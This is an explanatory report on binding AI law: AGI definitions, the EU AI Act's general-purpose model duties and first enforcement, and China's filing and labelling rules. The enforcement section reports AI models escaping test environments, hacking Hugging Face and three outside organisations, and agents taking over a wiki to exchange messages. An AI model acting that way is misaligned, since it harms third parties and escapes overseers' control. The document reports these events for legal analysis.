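# Binding rules for generative AI and what a governance framework for AGI would require

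## What counts as a binding rule, and what AGI means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, sound or video on request. A company builds it by training a model, a very large set of numerical weights, on existing material until the model can produce more of the same kind, and then training it further to give useful answers. Few governments had rules written for such systems when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of 2026, the European Union, China and several US states have binding rules that cover generative AI, but no US federal statute does, and no treaty limits AI development. The complaint that no binding policy covers generative AI dates from the months after ChatGPT's release and is still common.

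The complaint's accuracy depends on what counts as binding. Many people who make it worry less about today's chatbots than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. AGI is a much harder term to write into law.

Legal texts use a few other terms, and which one a law uses determines who has duties. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Aspen Digital's handbook for people who draft and interpret such texts, starts from the premise that no single definition of AI is correct and that each choice changes a law's scope and enforcement. The EU AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The models behind the well-known chatbots all fit this definition.

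A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. When seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, the promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. A company well behind the leaders, which would have promised almost nothing under the July wording, was now promising something about every new flagship model it made.

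An *agent* is a model that can act, for example by running programs, browsing, sending messages or calling on other AI systems, and that works through many steps without a person approving each one. The distinction matters for law because an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm through a person who reads its output.

### Four tests and five kinds of instrument

From here on, a rule is called binding if it places a legal duty on a named party and a public authority or court can enforce that duty with a sanction. This definition gives four tests. The rule must require a party to do or refrain from something, rather than state an aim the party shares. That party must be identifiable. Someone outside it must be able to find out whether it complied. And an authority or court must be able to impose a sanction for a breach. A duty that nobody can verify is still law,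 but the third test is included because such a duty changes little.

Most of what governments and companies have produced on AI takes one of five forms.

| Instrument | Duty | Named party | Someone able to check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Whatever the company chose to write | The company | Usually nobody outside | None as such |
| Voluntary government framework | None; a request | Companies that agree to join | A public agency, if the company lets it in | None |
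| Duty to publish and follow one's own plan | Yes, though the company writes the content | Developers that meet a legal test | A regulator, and anyone who reads the plan | Penalty for not publishing or for breaking the plan |
| Substantive safety standard | Yes, with content set by law or a regulator | Developers that meet a legal test | A regulator or independent evaluator with access | Penalty, or an order to change or withdraw the model |
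| Licence | Not to act before approval | Anyone who wants to carry on the activity | The licensing authority, in advance | Refusal, and penalties for going ahead anyway |

The White House commitments are the best-studied example of voluntary promises by AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what all 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief could copy to run a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

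These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and there can be good security reasons for saying nothing. But the uncertainty comes from how the promises were designed. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody created a mechanism to monitor the promises or to tell the public how companies had carried them out. They also describe advantages of promises, which let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimizing legal exposure, and follow the same practice in countries with different legal systems.

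President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary government framework. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the arrangement: developers may give the government a 30-day window with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and agencies including the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count. The checker here is formidable. The duty and the sanction are missing, so a developer can decline and suffer no penalty under the order, a gap that the Congressional Research Service flags itself. (An executive order does bind somebody, namely the federal agencies that take instructions from the president. Much confusion about American AI policy comes from reading such instructions as duties on companies.)

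A duty to publish and follow one's own plan adds a penalty to what began as a voluntary commitment. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had a safety framework, a written plan for testing models and limiting severe risks, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Laws in California and other states now require large developers to have one. The weakness of this approach is that a company can limit its duties by writing an undemanding plan.

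Under a substantive safety standard, the requirements are set outside the company. The EU AI Act partly does this. It also shows why documents should not be classified in isolation, since a document that isn't binding can still be connected to sanctions through one that is. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that neither the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines on it are binding. But companies sign the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, which is binding, and the guidelines carry weight because the Commission is the only enforcer.

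No US law requires a licence to develop or release a frontier model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, that some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years, and that the bill faces long odds in Congress.

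The table is ordered roughly by legal force, not by how much safety work gets done. OpenAI reached its 83% without the threat of a sanction, and a company could satisfy a publication law with a few pages of little substance. The case for binding rules rests more on the companies at the bottom of the range, and on the risk that companies may break their promises once keeping them becomes expensive.

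### How the complaint arose

In the first year after ChatGPT, the complaint that generative AI had no binding rules was close to accurate for the United States. The commitments companies made in July 2023 were voluntary promises, meant to apply until regulation on the same issues came into force. That September, according to Fortune (2023), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a London audience that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." He said decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation had lulled governments into inactivity. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, made the same comparison with medicines, food and cars at a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Dilemmas around Ethics in AI*, and called for binding safety standards like theirs.

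On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part applied directly to companies. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, which gave a named party a duty backed by statute. Days later, at a summit in Britain, most of the major American developers signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. In Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the writer describes thinking that the industry was getting gentle regulation on its own terms, then hearing from many people in the industry, and some academics, who thought even the order went too far.

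California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

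By early 2025 the one federal duty on developers of frontier models had gone, while the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues observe, were still in place. The four tests do not cover how long a rule lasts. A later president can revoke a duty imposed by executive order, which is a large part of why people who want binding rules want a statute.

Part of what Russell and Tegmark said is now out of date. The European duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, state laws followed in the US, and China already had rules for public chatbots in force when Russell spoke. A developer that sells frontier models worldwide now has some of the same kinds of legal duties as a sandwich shop, such as keeping records and reporting incidents. Russell's comparison with aircraft, in which he asked who would board a plane that nobody had tested, still applies. Aircraft need approval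 before they fly, and American law still has no equivalent requirement for AI models. As Cappelletti summarised it in September 2026, Congress "has so far done little to rein in the AI industry".

### Three definitions of AGI

A legislator who wanted to attach duties to AGI could choose from many definitions. Three have been particularly influential, and each has a different weakness.

The oldest of these definitions in use comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter's wording at least points to something measurable, but anyone applying it would have to decide which work counts and how to treat work that the market does not price. Timing is also a problem, because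 economic value appears when people use a system. A rule triggered by this definition could therefore take effect only after the system had spread through the economy, and it might never cover a system that its developer kept in-house.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposes a set of levels instead of a single threshold. It classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and by performance. The performance levels rise from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and "Expert" (at least the 90th) to "Superhuman". A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and the rating depends on what it can do,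 whether or not anyone has deployed it. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and suggests that "Competent AGI" best matches what most people had meant by AGI.

The grid appeals to lawmakers because duties could rise with its levels, but it includes no test for assigning a model to a level. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark of tasks, which did not exist. A regulator who declared a model "Competent" would have to defend in court the choice of tasks, the reading of "most", and the sample of skilled adults for each skill.

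*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the missing test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test measures ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. They are derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

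A statute needs a number, but this one has two defects as a legal trigger. First, people assess the tasks by hand, using whatever tests seem best at the time, so a developer and a regulator could arrive at different totals in good faith. Second, the score measures resemblance to a human mind, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not design it to measure danger or economic effect. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%, short of AGI, even if it could break into a power grid.

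The three definitions also compare the machine with different people: workers in general, adults skilled at the task in question, and the well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, would instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, although three of its authors also co-wrote the 2023 paper. It also raises a problem lawyers will recognise, that of defining exactly what is being tested. A modern system consists of a model plus instructions, tools and surrounding software, and its measured ability depends on all of them.

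The software around a model can change its test score considerably. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports these scores in response to two announcements that month. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI came years ago, with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, believes today's systems still learn too inefficiently to qualify. Both spoke to Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

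More evidence will probably not settle whether current systems are AGI, because the answer depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under one of five families of definition and not under three others. It could not be tested under the economic family because data on jobs were lacking. The scoring is one author's judgment, and newer models might change some of the verdicts. His more durable point is that whoever sets the working definition has the power to decide when regulation starts.

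One legal document did use AGI as a trigger. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which dates from 2019, Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when AGI had been achieved, and a 2023 agreement reportedly substituted a financial test: systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made the remaining payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Commercial motives may explain the change as well as any trouble with the definition. Still, two companies with a great deal of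 money at stake tried three ways of deciding when AGI had been achieved within seven years and then gave up, even though they could renegotiate whenever they liked, which a legislature cannot do.

Congress has used the term "artificial general intelligence" in law at least once, without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section does define "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop's article on the provision, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), borrowed a definition of AGI from IBM. Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here, because the section binds only the Defense Department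 and expires at the end of 2027.

The same vagueness would matter a great deal in a prohibition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the superintelligence it would outlaw as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which is close to the usual definitions of AGI. A judge who agreed with Agüera y Arcas could find that this covers products already on sale, while one who agreed with Bach could find that no existing system qualifies. The Act's alternative test is based on danger rather than resemblance to people. It asks whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Executive Order 14409 also focuses on danger, on a smaller scale, by sorting models according to what they can do in a cyberattack. The laws now in force mostly rely on cruder proxies that an official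 can verify, such as the amount of computation a developer used in training.

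## The European Union: duties on general-purpose models and their first enforcement

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts general-purpose models into two groups. All providers have duties to document and disclose. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", also have safety duties. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability and presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A *provider* is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Its headquarters can be anywhere, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

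### What every provider must document and publish

Most of the duties on all providers involve paperwork. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules begins with technical documentation of a model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use. A provider must keep this up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The provider must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model, whether or not they ask. These describe what the model is for, how to integrate it and where its training data came from, so that a company making a recruitment tool, for instance, can judge the model's limits and meet its own duties under the Act.

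Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' objections to the use of their work. They must publish a summary of the content they trained on, the only one of these documents that the Act requires them to show the general public. The European Commission's template calls for descriptions of public and private datasets and a list of all the large publicly available ones. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

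Some developers have fewer duties. A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free licence and doesn't charge for the model doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. A company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes.

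### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this duty can start before the model exists. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the safety duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

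The Act then adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures.
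- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

These duties are substantive, since a provider could file every document on time and still break the law by testing badly. But they are also very general, and the Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for meeting the documentation duty. The copyright chapter requires a company's web crawlers to obey the machine-readable instructions that site owners use to keep them out.

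The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a safety framework that states in advance which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It must then send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, normally before the model goes on the market. Each signatory sets its own risk levels, but the Office can object to its reasoning. The chapter also defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines for incident reports. An initial report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

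Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, and has to show the Commission that its alternative means of complying are adequate. For a year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

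### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed a large part of the AI Act, though it is commonly thought to have postponed the whole law. The delay applies to the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, describes how the original proposal made this delay conditional on whether technical standards were ready.

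The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension matters less as companies replace those models.

The Omnibus also gave some companies a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI output. It made the Act stricter in one area by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In January 2026, such images had appeared on the social network X, and the Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it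 opened an investigation of X over its chatbot Grok.

### The Commission's powers, and the staff to use them

The Commission, rather than 27 national authorities, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German AI news site, describes the four articles of the Act that contain the Commission's powers.

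| Article | Power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Requests for information | The Commission can demand documents and answers |
| 92 | Evaluation | It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Orders | It can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

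The €15 million ceiling matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds it. Agence Europe's *Implementation of European artificial intelligence legislation and new transparency requirements to begin* gave a ceiling of €35 million or 7%, but that is the maximum for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model, so even a company that expects to win a dispute over its safety measures has a reason to cooperate. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

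*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the procedure in July 2026. The Commission's evaluators may ask for source code, model weights, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators try. These powers go well beyond what an outside tester could demand from a company that takes part voluntarily. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the company or its competitors over the previous 12 months.

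The Commission can request information, test models and order changes without opening proceedings. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, notify the provider of its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The provider can see the case file only after receiving those findings. Under the regulation that sets this procedure, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, or five years from its end if the conduct continued. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market in the meantime if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act.

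All this depends on a fairly small staff. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given the European Parliament similar numbers, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning and research group, said about 35 people work on enforcement, though she may have been counting only the compliance team.

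The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. That is more than twice the current size of the two relevant teams. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists to help, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). People who work with providers can also help by reporting violations through a whistleblower tool. Touzet's answer to the shortage was to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models.

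### The enforcement record so far

For the first year the AI Office had no power to compel anyone, so it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, private discussions in which its staff go over a provider's safety practices. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office still prefers to start with these dialogues and uses its formal powers when they fail to resolve its concerns.

The first serious test of the rules came days before those powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Foo reported for Reuters on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. Officials said they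 would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. MLex, a regulatory news service, described them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act and said they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Cornelißen, drawing on Agence Europe, writes that most recipients were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not say at that stage whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

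In September attention shifted to the duty to report incidents. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a wiki to exchange messages. The Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report," but would not say when it had arrived (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it. Without the date of the report, nobody outside the company and the Commission can judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

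Regnier spoke more sharply on September 11, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen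 said one of the office's questions was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month (Newpost, *Bloomberg*, 2026, in Greek). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

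Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them against the two companies. Touzet had said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new tools early. But a fine that a court later overturned would also set a tone, and the Commission has political reasons to prepare its case carefully. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

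### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Both cases are legally difficult because the models caused harm during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service. According to Constantin and Stanciuc, lawyers argued in October that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

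The plain words of the exemption support their reading. It also fits the Act's structure. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so the developer of an unreleased model would not yet be its provider. There is also a policy argument for this reading, because safety testing means provoking dangerous behaviour on purpose, and a company that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might run fewer or easier tests.

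People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The law gives this view some support, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin during training. Neither duty would make much sense if a provider's responsibilities began only at release. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so a company could not rely on it when testing a version it already sold in Europe.

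*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions". That exclusion probably doesn't apply to a model that accidentally escapes a simulated environment and breaks into a real company's computers, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from an authority.

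The Commission might have a stronger case under its own broad reading of "placing on the market". That reading, set out in its General FAQ, covers models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that helps run a commercial service could be covered, but a model that was only undergoing a security test probably would not be. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

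Timing could cause a further dispute. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026, after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the conduct was already unlawful at the time.

On balance, the Commission has a reasonable case where a company released the model before or after testing it, and a much weaker one where the model never left the company. A ruling for the lawyers would also produce an odd result, because a doctoral student who uploaded a small model could then have legal duties that a large company does not have while it tests its most powerful one. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may face liability under the Act for publishing their models and code online alongside a paper, which they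 do routinely.

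## Filing before release and labelling of output: China and other national laws

Like the EU, China regulates generative AI mainly when it is offered to the public, but a Chinese company usually has to go through the authorities first. Seven central government ministries and agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those that other companies access through a programming interface. They don't apply to a company or university that develops and uses generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer running a dangerous test in-house would therefore have a clearer exemption than the one OpenAI and Anthropic may claim in Europe.

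### How a company files a service

The filing duty applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules and is wide enough to cover most public chatbots. The company must assess the service's security before filing it. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" system, in which the company files its algorithm with the central regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its generative service with the regulator's provincial office. The central regulator then publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a local registration.

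*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, sets out what a company has to test in its training data, its model and the safety measures around the model. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy. It puts a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

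The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The document also requires a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain, which has more to do with dependence on foreign technology than with chatbot output. In November 2025, a recommended national standard with similar tests replaced the document.

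Chinese law distinguishes filing from licensing, and the Interim Measures deal with permits in a separate article. In practice, filing resembles licensing, because a company that launches a covered service without completing the filing risks an order to suspend the service. Judging by the number of services registered, the requirement is not very restrictive. The register held 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). It held 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*). By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*).

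The last two months of that period added 133 services, more than two a day. Three of them run on phones and one offers humanlike companionship, a type of product for which the regulator published draft rules in December 2025. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were already on the register in early 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). These totals don't show how many companies gave up, waited months or changed their models to get through, so they can't be used to judge how strict the officials are.

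### What the provider answers for

In China, a provider is legally responsible as the "producer" of the content its service generates. The central government requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes ethnic hatred or harms the nation's image. Some of the other duties resemble European rules. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, take steps against discrimination and avoid collecting unnecessary personal information. They must also try to keep minors from becoming addicted to the service.

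A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

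These rules pass all four tests for a binding rule. Their weakness is vagueness. A company cannot know in advance everything an official might consider harmful to the nation's image, so it has a reason to censor more than the text requires, although the limit on refusals slightly reduces that incentive.

### How labels work, and how they come off

A company can mark AI output with a visible notice, metadata, or a watermark. China has required visible notices and metadata in some form since January 2023, when its rules on "deep synthesis" took effect. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (ocpl) traces all the later labelling rules to that system of visible and hidden marks. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) filled in the details and took effect on September 1, 2025.

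Text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes that might mislead the public must carry a visible notice. A mandatory standard, which Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) identifies as GB 45438-2025, prescribes the format. The options include the letters "AI" in text or superscript, a spoken notice and a rhythm in the audio, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Visible notices are easy to remove by cropping an image or deleting a line of text. A provider may also lawfully supply a copy without a visible notice if a user asks for one, as long as it first explains the user's own labelling duties and keeps logs for at least six months.

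Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. China requires the metadata in AI-generated files to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. An investigator could use these to find the provider, and perhaps use the provider's logs to find the user. But a screenshot doesn't keep the original image's metadata, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold metadata.

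A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can change pixel values by amounts too small to see. A text generator can slightly favour certain words wherever several would do, so that a detector with the right key finds more of them than expected by chance. Watermarks survive copying better than metadata does. However, heavy editing or processing by another AI model can weaken an image watermark, and paraphrasing or translation can destroy a text watermark. A short text contains too few word choices to hold a reliable pattern. If the software around a model adds the watermark, anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without that software.

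China encourages watermarks without requiring them. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the head of the regulator's technology bureau said the choice reflected what most platforms could do and afford. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must add a visible notice saying so. If only the user says it is, the notice must say that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform itself finds traces of AI, the notice must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The official added that platforms have no general duty to run AI detectors. He also reported that labelling had spread quickly, but he was assessing his own bureau's rules.

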